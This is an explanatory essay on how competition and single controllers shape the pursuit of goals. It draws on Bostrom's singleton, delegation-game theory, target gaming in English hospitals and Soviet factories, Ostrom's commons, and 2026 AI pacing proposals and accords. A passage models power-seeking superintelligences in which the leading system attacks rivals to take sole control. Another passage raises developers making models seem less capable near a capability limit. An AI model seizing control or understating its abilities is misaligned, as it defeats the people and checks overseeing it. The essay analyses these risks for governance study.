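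A lone developer may also influence its rivals in a way that the contest leaves out. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so one company's voluntary policy can help change the rules for all of them. But this is evidence about publishing a framework, not about pausing. Pausing might have influenced lawmakers more, or it might have removed the company from the discussion.

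Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from its stated reasons whether competition forced the change or served as an excuse. In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic commits to following its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This may eventually help settle the question, because if the others did follow them and Anthropic still fell short, competition would not be the reason.

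## What a single controlling agent would need in order to do better

When no competitor can hold to the goal alone, Alexander's remedy is to put all of them under an agent that has no competitors. His sixth premise is that such an agent does not have to compete, because nobody can undercut or defy it. Nick Bostrom makes a careful argument for something similar about the evolution of minds, and its steps are much the same.

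### Bostrom's case for a singleton

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which competition removes everything we value, even though technology keeps improving. In one, people who have uploaded their minds to computers start to outsource skills they used to have themselves, such as arithmetic, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and lose out. The world ends up full of intricate, productive systems, perhaps none of them conscious. In the other future, the workers are conscious, but those who never stop for friendship, music or jokes have outcompeted everyone else.

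Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution is heading toward either future, and asks what could prevent such an outcome if it were. He calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their worthwhile pursuits. He argues that stopping other kinds of agent from appearing wouldn't work, because some people would already choose to become one, and others would change as they learned or added new abilities. To prevent all such changes, a society would have to ban nearly all experimentation.

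The remaining option is to change which agents prosper. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues only where it is most useful. Bostrom gives three reasons not to leave this to individuals spending their own money. More efficient agents might rob the others or bend the law in their favour. Eudaemonic agents might have descendants who don't share their values. And if a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, each can leave the others to pay for them.

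A single country that adopted this policy would face the same problem in competition with other countries. Suppose two countries start with equal wealth. One supports its eudaemonic residents and grows by 2% a year, while the other does not and grows by 3%. After a century the first country has 27% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries it has less than 1%. A singleton has no such competitor, so it can accept lower productivity without being outgrown.

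After a century, the slower region is still seven times richer than it was at the start. Bostrom distinguishes dying out from having an ever smaller share, but he thinks even the smaller share would be a disaster, because the faster growers would use up space and materials that could have gone to something worthwhile. People who care mostly about keeping what they have might find a shrinking share tolerable if the richer region left them alone.

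He also uses "singleton" broadly when he claims that only a singleton could control evolution. He imagines a war that ends with a permanent alliance, some of whose members are eudaemonic agents with guaranteed security, and he counts that alliance as a kind of singleton. His argument therefore supports some way of coordinating everyone, and Alexander's Gardener is only one candidate.

For a Gardener to do better than the competitors it replaces, four things have to be true:

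- It wants the goal itself and not a proxy for it.
- It can see whether those below it serve the goal.
- Its own goal stays stable.
- It can discover its mistakes without rivals to learn from.

None of these follows from having no rivals.

### What removing the rivals removes

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a way to separate the problems that a single controller solves from those it still has. In a delegation game, several principals each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then interact. Things can go wrong because an agent doesn't do what its principal wants (a failure of control) or because the agents work badly together (a failure of cooperation).

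The paper's example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a coast road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the coast road 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. Suppose for now that each car's preferences exactly match its passenger's. The motorway is then the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they split up, one would get 6 and the other 2, an average of 4. Control is perfect because the preferences match, so the whole loss comes from a failure to cooperate.

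Suppose one person owns both cars and cares only about the total gain. She would like to send one car down each road, for a gain of 2. But if each car still chooses whichever road is best for it, both take the motorway and she gains nothing. She has no other principal to cooperate with, so the problem is now that she doesn't control the cars.

Sourbut and colleagues prove a general limit on how much the principals can lose, on average, compared with the best they could achieve. With n principals, the loss is at most

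(4K/n) × Σ m(1 − IA) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC) × (w⋆ − w₀)] + R.

The first term adds up the mismatches between each principal and its agent. IA is 1 if the two have identical preferences, m is the strength of the principal's preferences, and K is a constant. In the second term, w⋆ is the best average payoff the agents could reach together, w₀ is the worst average that can result when every agent responds perfectly to the others, and w_ε is the worst when they make mistakes. CC measures, from 0 to 1, how well the agents overcome their conflicts. The number r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals', and R is a remainder that is zero if one conversion rate fits every pair.

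With one principal and one agent, the agent has nobody else to respond to. The worst result of a perfect response is then simply the best result available, so w₀ equals w⋆ and the term with CC disappears. R disappears too. What remains is

4K × m(1 − IA) + r × (w⋆ − w_ε),

which is the loss from an agent that wants something else plus the loss from an agent that makes mistakes. Sourbut and colleagues don't discuss this special case, but it follows directly from their theorem. Removing rivals removes the cooperation problem and leaves the control problem as it was.

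A real controller would have far more than one agent. Sourbut and colleagues leave games with one principal and many agents to future work, but the example of the two cars shows that conflicts between agents can return inside a single organisation. Even agents who all want the same thing can fail to coordinate. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that in some games, tiny mistakes by each agent are enough to move the group from the best possible outcome almost to the worst.

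### Where the controller gets its goal

A controller can be free of competition and still want the wrong thing. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an employer with no rivals for its staff still set some bonuses wrongly because it wanted profit. In an early message about singletons, Bostrom (1998) connected the idea with global efficiency, but said the singleton hypothesis doesn't specify what the world would be efficient for.

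The way a controller comes to power may make it more likely to have the wrong goal. Manheim points out that if AI systems compete and one wins quickly, the winner will be the system whose goals best suited winning. He finds it implausible that those goals would also suit humanity as a whole. The process described in the first five premises of Alexander's argument would then have shaped the controller's goals before the sixth premise could apply.

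How much this matters depends on how much wanting the goal reduces a contender's chance of winning. Suppose ten organisations compete to become the controller. Five want the goal, and each of these is half as likely to win as each of the other five. The probability that the winner wants the goal is then one in three, compared with one in two if the winner were chosen at random. If the controller had to get through three rounds with the same handicap in each, the probability would be one in nine.

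Manheim's point is a strong reason to distrust a controller that wins a long, hard race, but a weaker reason to distrust one that wins a short race through luck or a head start. A contender that postpones pursuing its goal until it has won may have no handicap. Bostrom would prefer to avoid the race, and writes in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton created in advance might share the benefits more fairly than one formed by whoever first gets a decisive technology. Its creators would then have to agree on its goal, and they could still get it wrong.

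### What subordinates let the controller see

Soviet planners could set a factory any target, but they had to rely on its manager to find out what it could produce. They also tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so a manager who beat the plan by a large margin could expect a harder target the next year. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, cite the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%.

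Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical account of it in 1980. Suppose a director earns 100 roubles for every tonne above the target, and each year the planners raise the target by half of any excess. One extra tonne this year earns him 100 roubles. If his later output doesn't change, next year's target is half a tonne higher than it would have been, the following year's a quarter of a tonne higher, and so on. He loses 50 roubles, then 25, then 12.5. At an interest rate of 10%, these losses are worth 83 roubles today, so the real reward for the extra tonne is only 17. In general, a bonus of b is worth

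b × i / (i + λ),

where i is the interest rate and λ is the share of the excess that the planners add to the next target. A director about to retire keeps the full 100.

One planner and one factory are enough to produce this effect. The planner could avoid it by setting the same target for every factory, whatever each produced last year. But then a factory that could easily exceed the target has no reason to. Bevan and Hood note that efforts to reduce one of these problems tend to make the other worse.

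Bevan and Hood mainly study the English health service, which the government began to run in a somewhat similar way. From 2001 the Department of Health published an annual star rating for each health organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which mattered most. By the mid-2000s the system covered about 600 organisations. A bad rating embarrassed managers publicly, and they could lose their jobs over it. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, so they offer a useful comparison.

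| Target | Official figures | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than four hours in the department | Those staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April–June 2004 | For 2004–05 the official share within four hours was 96%, but only 77% in a survey of patients |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but the worst managed nearly 70% by the end of 2002–03 | In a third of services, investigators found signs that staff had "corrected" times to below eight minutes |
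| Nobody waits over 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody in England by March 2003, but 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Spot checks at 41 organisations found deliberate misreporting at three |

Some of the improvement was probably real. Patients were more satisfied where they spent less time in emergency departments, and misreporting at three of 41 organisations seems too limited to explain such a wide gap with the rest of the United Kingdom. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that the system worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times. Bevan and Hood are more cautious. They call the reported improvements dramatic, but say nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine or how much other care suffered.

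Care clearly suffered in some places. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Other hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances' next calls. Some put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds. A study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its treatment.

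Good and bad results could look the same from the centre. An organisation that reported meeting its targets might have been performing well overall, but it might also have neglected whatever had no target, met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or made up the figures. The government could have found out more by auditing the figures systematically, but it didn't. Bevan and Hood say that a suspicious reader might see this as a deliberate choice not to look. A controller also needs inspectors who don't themselves gain from good numbers. Soviet supervisors often had an interest in the same success indicators as the factories they supervised, so they tolerated or even encouraged false reports.

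Targets may also change the people who have to meet them. Bevan and Hood divide providers into saints, who report their own failures; honest triers, who don't report them but don't falsify data; gamers, who share the government's aims but will falsify data if it benefits them; and a few who reject those aims. They suggest that honest providers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to behave like the gamers. If so, a controller can reduce its subordinates' intrinsic motivation even without outside competition.

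These cases don't isolate the effect of having a controller, because the subordinates also competed. The star ratings let everyone compare hospitals, and Soviet factories took part in official contests for awards. But many targets were fixed, so an ambulance service could meet its 75% target whatever its neighbours did. It would have had the same reason to alter its recorded times if it had been the only service in the country. For fixed targets, the control problem is enough to explain the false figures.

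Rulers of whole countries may face the same difficulty. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported economic growth with night-time light recorded by satellites. Light tends to increase with economic activity and is hard for governments to fake. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, he used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, even after he accounted for many other features of each country. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that 2% becomes 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that grew by 52% over 21 years would appear to have grown by 75%.

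The gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth or before elections (Martinez, April 2018 draft). This makes deliberate exaggeration a more likely explanation than a harmless difference in how autocracies use electric light.

But the figures don't show whether local officials inflated their reports and misled the ruler, or the ruler inflated the total to impress the public and may have known the truth. Only the first would show that a controller can't see what is happening. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary also mentions that the Soviet state executed the organisers of the 1937 census because it disliked their results. This gave later officials a strong reason to report what the leadership wanted to hear.

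### Keeping the goal the same

Even a controller that begins with the right goal may last a very long time, and small changes to its goal could add up. If the goal moved by 2° in a random direction each generation, like the arrows in Braganza's model, it would typically be 10° from the original after 25 generations and 40° after 400. At 40°, work aimed at the new goal advances the original one 77% as much as the same effort aimed directly at it would.

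Bostrom suggests several safeguards in *The Future of Human Evolution*. An upload who plans to change its own mind could first give trusted friends, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if the earlier self would have disapproved. A singleton that sends out colonists could give each a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to any descendants. The singleton would demand ever stricter checks as technology improves, so that the chance of a defection falls towards zero.

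This is enough only if the chance of failure falls fast enough. If each generation has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a million generations is about 63%. If the chance starts at one in a million and halves every generation, the total chance of failure never exceeds two in a million, however many generations follow. If the chance instead falls to half its starting value in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on, it also approaches zero, but failure is certain if the line continues forever.

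The economist Robin Hanson has a more basic objection to relying on a world without competitors. He argues that people once lived in many small cultures with different norms, and that war, famine and disease removed the cultures whose norms worked badly. In the last few centuries, these cultures have largely merged into a single world culture. It faces much weaker selection, but its values still change quickly, so he expects it to drift towards norms that make it less able to sustain itself. He sees falling birth rates as one sign of this. He therefore thinks the danger is too little competition, and a singleton would remove what remains.

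Hanson and Bostrom judge cultures by different standards. Hanson asks whether a culture can sustain itself, while Bostrom fears that the one that lasts may contain nothing worth having. Hanson's concern matters because a culture that dies out can't serve any goal, but selection for survival protects a goal only where that goal helps the culture survive. Birth rates are also weak evidence for such a large claim, since they could fall for reasons that have little to do with the number of competing cultures.

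A defender of a single controlling agent can accept that values drift when selection doesn't maintain them, but argue that the agent, unlike evolution, could deliberately keep its values fixed. This argument is strongest for a machine, whose goal can be stored and checked, and weakest for a government, whose officials retire and whose successors may want something else. But an agent that can never change its goal also can't correct a mistake in it.

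### Finding mistakes without rivals

Bostrom himself says that under a singleton, "All the eggs are in one basket." If one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, other countries may overtake it, and some of its people may leave. Foreign inventions may reach it, and its citizens can see that people live better elsewhere. None of this would happen under a bad singleton.

He replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders and let them experiment, since it could still step in if something went badly wrong. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine might do little more than guarantee security, and most people might hardly notice it.

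The English star ratings show that this kind of internal variety can be useful. All four countries of the United Kingdom had the same national government, but only England used the ratings, and comparing it with the others gave researchers some of their best evidence that waiting times really had fallen. A singleton could do the same by trying a policy in only some regions. It would still have to compare the right results, since a comparison of waiting times alone would have favoured England without showing that some eye patients had lost their sight.

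Outside measures such as night-time lights can also expose false reports. But satellite images are reliable partly because nobody's job depends on them. If a world government rewarded governors for brightness, the governors could leave the street lights on all night.

A controller's internal structure probably also matters. *The Personalist Penalty* compares economic growth in democracies with growth in autocracies that have strong institutions and in personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power. It uses eight sets of growth figures and eight ways of classifying autocracies. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist ones. This fits the idea that a ruler needs people who can tell him he is wrong. But growth is only a proxy for good government, and all these regimes had rivals abroad.

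### One dominant AI or many

The same disagreement is now prominent in discussions of AI. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a future with one superintelligence to a future with many. They assume that each system seeks power and can plan strategically, and they suppose for illustration that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. Humanity would then have a 10% chance of a good outcome with one system, while with a large number of systems, about a tenth would be aligned. They tentatively prefer the second future because the aligned minority could protect people or bring them into a coalition, much as small countries gain influence through alliances.

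Whether many systems are safer than one depends on how many must be aligned to protect people. Suppose there are 100 systems, and each has a 10% chance of being aligned, independently of the rest. The chance that at least five are aligned is about 98%, but the chance that most are is practically zero. Many systems are therefore far safer than one if five aligned systems are enough, but a single system with the same 10% chance is safer if it takes a majority.

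Independence is also a doubtful assumption. If developers train all their systems by similar methods, the same flaw may appear in every one. In the extreme case, either all 100 are aligned or none are, and having more systems doesn't improve the odds.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many systems to one, but they admit that many systems might fight each other and harm people in the process. Their preference rests partly on a judgement that lasting conflict is not too likely. They acknowledge that if it is more likely than they think, it could be safer to gamble once on a single system.

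Another argument for many systems, made in 2026, is that if no system can seize control, developers can study the faults of early systems and correct them in later ones. People have solved most technical problems this way, but developers would have to get a single dominant system right the first time. However, defences that stop a badly aligned system from taking over would also stop a well-aligned one from disarming its dangerous rivals, so people would have to live with both kinds of system.

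Those who favour a single controller can reply that the friendly tenth may shrink. If aligned systems grow more slowly than the others because they spend some of their resources on helping people, their share will keep falling, like that of the slower region. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment has a fixed population, so it doesn't address this possibility. To answer the objection, one would have to show that the aligned systems lose little by helping, or that people and their allies can stop the others from using their advantage.

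But the way in which one system would come to dominate gives a reason to doubt the single controller too. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the leading system attacks any potential rival as soon as it can. It ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system is behind the first. If an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defence 3 days and the lag is 60 days, the leader wins. If an attack takes 30 days and the lag is only 15, the second system has its defence ready after 18 days and both survive. The leader's chance of winning depends on its speed and its head start, and on its willingness to attack. Whether it is aligned doesn't appear in the condition at all. A leader that was too scrupulous to attack would leave its rivals in place, so a system that had taken control in this way would be one that had no such scruples, or that had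 decided to set them aside.

People who prefer a single controller can point out that competitors have control problems too. A firm with ten rivals also has to find out what its staff are doing, which may be just as hard for it as for a monopoly, and competition adds pressures of its own. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats Soviet factories or English hospitals as proof that central control is worse. It doesn't show that a single controller is better, because competitors can replace, escape or copy one another when one of them gets control badly wrong.

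Bostrom writes that even if only a singleton could prevent the futures he describes, which policies make sense today is a separate question, because creating a singleton might also increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

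## Agreements and enforced rules among competitors

There are alternatives to both a single controller and unrestricted competition. Competitors can agree to hold back, or somebody can enforce a rule against one harmful practice and leave them free to compete in every other way. Alexander counts both as coordination. How well they work depends a great deal on who can detect a breach and what consequences the violator faces.

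### Why detection matters more than goodwill

In the two-actor contest, with r and g both 1, each actor received a payoff of 2.00 when both showed restraint at x = 0.5 and 1.96 when both chased the proxy. An actor that cheated on a restrained rival received 2.05, so cheating is the better choice in a single round.

If the contest repeats, each actor can promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and threaten to chase the proxy for ever after the first breach. The threat is credible, because an actor whose rival is chasing the proxy can do no better than chase it too. Cheating then brings one gain of 0.051, followed by a loss of 0.043 in every later round. With δ again standing for the value of the next round relative to this one, restraint is stable when

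0.043 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.051,

which means that δ must be at least about 0.54. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the contest will soon end. If each round has an even chance of being the last, δ can't be above 0.5, and the agreement fails however patient the actors are.

This assumes that the rival notices cheating at once. If the cheat gains for four rounds before the rival notices, δ⁴ must be at least 0.54, so δ must be at least 0.86. The table also shows the results when both actors care twice as much about the goal.

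| Rounds of gain before punishment | Lowest δ when g = 1 | Lowest δ when g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Doubling the actors' goodwill hardly helps the agreement, so it can't make up for slow detection. The actors gain less by cheating, but they would also drift less if the agreement collapsed, so the threat of collapse deters cheating less. More goodwill still helps where there is no agreement, lowering x from 0.604 to 0.556.

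With ten actors and a prize of 10, δ has to be at least 0.62 even if detection is immediate. Cheating is also harder to spot among many competitors. One cheat costs each of the others 4% of its prize money, compared with 9% when there are only two actors, and they could easily mistake a 4% loss for bad luck.

They might also punish someone who has done nothing wrong. If each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a threat of permanent punishment will end the agreement after 20 rounds on average. A milder threat can also deter cheating. When δ is 0.9 and detection is immediate, two rounds of proxy-chasing followed by a return to the agreement are enough.

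The same calculation can sustain a harmful agreement. Two petrol stations can keep their prices high if each threatens to undercut the other permanently should the other cut prices first, which is why competition law forbids many agreements between rivals. Restraint in the contest serves the goal only because the actors are holding back from something harmful.

### What an enforcer can change

When competitors can't sustain an agreement on their own, an enforcer can change what they gain by breaking it. Of the ways to do this, making the proxy worth less requires the least information. In a contest with very many actors, halving r lowers x from 0.683 to 0.604 and raises the goal's value from 0.87 to 0.96. A ministry could halve r by turning half of the schools' test-based funding into a flat grant. It would need to know how much it pays out, but not what happens in classrooms.

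Schools would also have less reason to work hard, an effect missing from the contest because every actor's total effort is fixed. The ministry can weaken only the rewards it controls, so much of the pressure remains if parents still choose schools by their scores. People can also work around a definition of "reward", as when employers under a bonus cap offer perks instead.

A cap on the score is more precise. If points above 0.5 earned nothing, neither rival would go beyond 0.5. The enforcer needs to see only the score, but it must know roughly where the best point lies, because a cap of 0.65 would not affect rivals who already stop at 0.604. Capping the practice, say at two hours of drilling a week, requires an inspector who can tell drilling from teaching, because a school could otherwise rename its drilling "revision" and comply with the rule without returning any novels to the syllabus.

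The enforcer could instead improve the measure by adding a test of what the first one leaves out. It could give only one of the two each year, chosen at random after the teaching is over. An hour spent on either kind of work would then have the same expected reward, and the two rivals would go back to 0.5. This works only if the enforcer can measure the neglected work at least occasionally and nobody can predict which test it will choose. Schools would then have reason to drill for both tests and neglect anything that neither covers.

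Auditors look at conduct directly. Cheating in the contest gains 0.051 per round, so if an auditor visits in one round out of ten and always recognises cheating, the fine must be at least 0.51 to deter it, about a quarter of what an honest actor gets per round. If the auditor misses half the cases, the fine must double. Auditors need to see what people do as well as what they write down, because records can be false, as some of the English ambulance times were. Competitors can also start aiming to pass the audit instead of pursuing the original goal. Where competitors choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors may compete on leniency, as garages seem to have done with emissions tests.

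Liability requires very little knowledge in advance. A court doesn't have to understand coffee growing to make a grower pay for poisoning his customers, but it does have to observe the harm afterwards and trace it to him, which takes a lot of knowledge. In the earlier example, spraying raised a grower's income from 100 to 121 a season. If his customers have a one-in-ten chance of proving their case, the damages must be at least 210 to deter him, which is more than he earns in a season and perhaps more than he could ever pay. He also has a reason to avoid provable harm instead of harm itself, for example by choosing a pesticide whose effects take twenty years to appear.

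### Ostrom's villages

Competitors can enforce rules on one another without a higher authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had avoided ruining such resources for centuries, without government control or division into private property. Many economists had assumed that one or the other was necessary.

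In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The villagers counted the cows when the herd went up the mountain. A local official could fine offenders and keep half of the money, which gave him a reason to check. Winter feed was a reasonably good proxy for a fair share of the grazing, because a farmer can't easily fake a supply of hay.

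Around Valencia in Spain, farmers took turns drawing water from irrigation canals. A farmer whose turn was ending would have liked a little longer, but the next farmer was already waiting beside the canal. Because the farmers were competing for water, they quickly noticed anyone who overran a turn, with almost no extra effort.

Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted shared several features. It was clear who belonged, the rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them. The people who watched for breaches were users themselves or answered to users. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders, and users had inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Governments let users make their own rules. Larger systems had several layers of these arrangements.

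Laboratory experiments by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) support the idea that people can enforce agreements among themselves. When players sharing a resource could fine each other but not talk, the cost of the fines used up much of the benefit. Groups that talked first and chose to adopt a system of fines came close to the best possible result.

Her evidence refutes the claim that only an outside ruler can stop this kind of overuse, but it doesn't show how often users succeed. She chose many of her cases because they had lasted, and she described fisheries whose users never agreed. The groups had between 50 and 15,000 members, each within a single country. Many members expected their children to use the same pasture or canal, so they had reason to value the future highly. Overuse also harmed the members themselves. The garages and car owners who benefited from a lenient emissions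 test had no such reason to report each other, since most of the pollution harmed strangers.

### Whether an enforcer of one rule is a single controlling agent

Suppose a fisheries agency sets a catch limit that no boat can defy. A supporter of Alexander's sixth premise could say that the agency is a single controlling agent over fishing, since it has no rival there and the boats stopped overfishing only because an authority above them limited their competition. Bostrom's broad use of "singleton", which covers a permanent alliance and even a shared moral code, lends some support to this answer.

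The other answer is that such an agency lacks most of the features of a single controlling agent. It enforces a catch limit but can't impose a goal on everything done by the crews, who still compete over price, freshness and speed. A parliament can abolish the agency, and a court can overrule it. Even worldwide enforcement doesn't always require a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, separate governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out.

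The second answer is more useful. If every effective rule counted as a single controlling agent, premise 6 would be true by definition and would not support the case for a Gardener with power over everything. The first answer is right, though, that a rule has to cover every competitor that could take business from those who obey it. A national catch limit won't save fish that foreign boats can also reach. So the enforcer may need power over a very large area, even if only on a narrow subject.

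### Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

AI companies began publicly looking for such a rule in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that accepts something close to premise 5. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of that automation.

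The statement doesn't commit any company to anything. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped it would help establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. That could help, because competitors are unlikely to negotiate restraint if each thinks the others don't want it.

In September, seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, "employee-like access" to its work. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally,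 democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company would do the same, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement on pace, and the repeated contest supports this view. An on-site evaluator might notice a forbidden training run within days, while rivals might otherwise learn of it only when the model appeared. But a voluntary commitment has no fixed penalty. A company that shut out its evaluators would lose credibility and perhaps some staff and customers.

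The second step soon faced a challenge under competition law. On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies made a pact to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. ETV Bharat reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking the government for rules.

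Publicly agreeing with an essay is much less than making a detailed pact, and the court may reject the claim. The suit could still discourage companies from discussing limits on their pace. Amodei had foreseen this problem and suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman said there was no need to wait for one. Ostrom's villagers rarely faced it, because their governments let them make rules together. But the subscribers' worry is also reasonable, because an agreement to improve products more slowly can protect profits as easily as it protects the public.

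### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checking:

- controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them breaking into computer systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
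- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest.

The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is also not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

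Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own, so auditors may compete on leniency here too. The auditor's task is also narrow. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has auditors assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed.

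These gaps may narrow. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists some deadlines they accepted on 3 December. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by the end of January 2027. Its board committee should also aim to review compliance by the January date. These deadlines let outsiders see whether a company has acted, though a company can hire an auditor on time and learn very little from the audit.

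Some binding rules are also emerging. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, that Illinois has passed legislation for safety audits, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles. The firm also warns that the companies' regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

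### From promises to penalties

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) argues that competition, as well as rules, can raise standards, in what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice.

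This gives companies a second proxy to compete on, without any enforcer. It has the usual weakness of a proxy, which Zvi Mowshowitz partly identifies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, so rivals may learn what sounds good to Anthropic rather than what matters to researchers. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, rivals could match them all and still not be safe.

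Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. The company will wait 14 days before using a new leading model in research meant to make later models more capable.

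Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody outside saw the original date. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Investors' power to sue may therefore have done more to make the safety promise believable than the promise itself did.

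OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they also argue that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", so their plan falls between free rivalry and a single controller. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of the next level of capability before moving up to it.

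Their suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies calculate it differently, which makes their models hard to compare. If limits depend on perplexity, a company near a limit would also want its model to seem less capable, and it might concentrate on abilities that perplexity barely measures. UA.News adds that OpenAI hasn't specified what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

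Amodei's proposed law would have more force. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) explains that it would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. A developer that lost months of sales on a blocked model would lose far more than one that only attracted criticism. The law could limit either the computing power that companies use to improve AI or the abilities a model may have without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers to limit abilities and leaves the exact thresholds to regulators. Abilities are closer to what people are worried about but much harder to test. Computing power is easier to observe, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it.

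Some critics, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would leave companies less room to negotiate, but someone would still have to judge when a system was too powerful to control.

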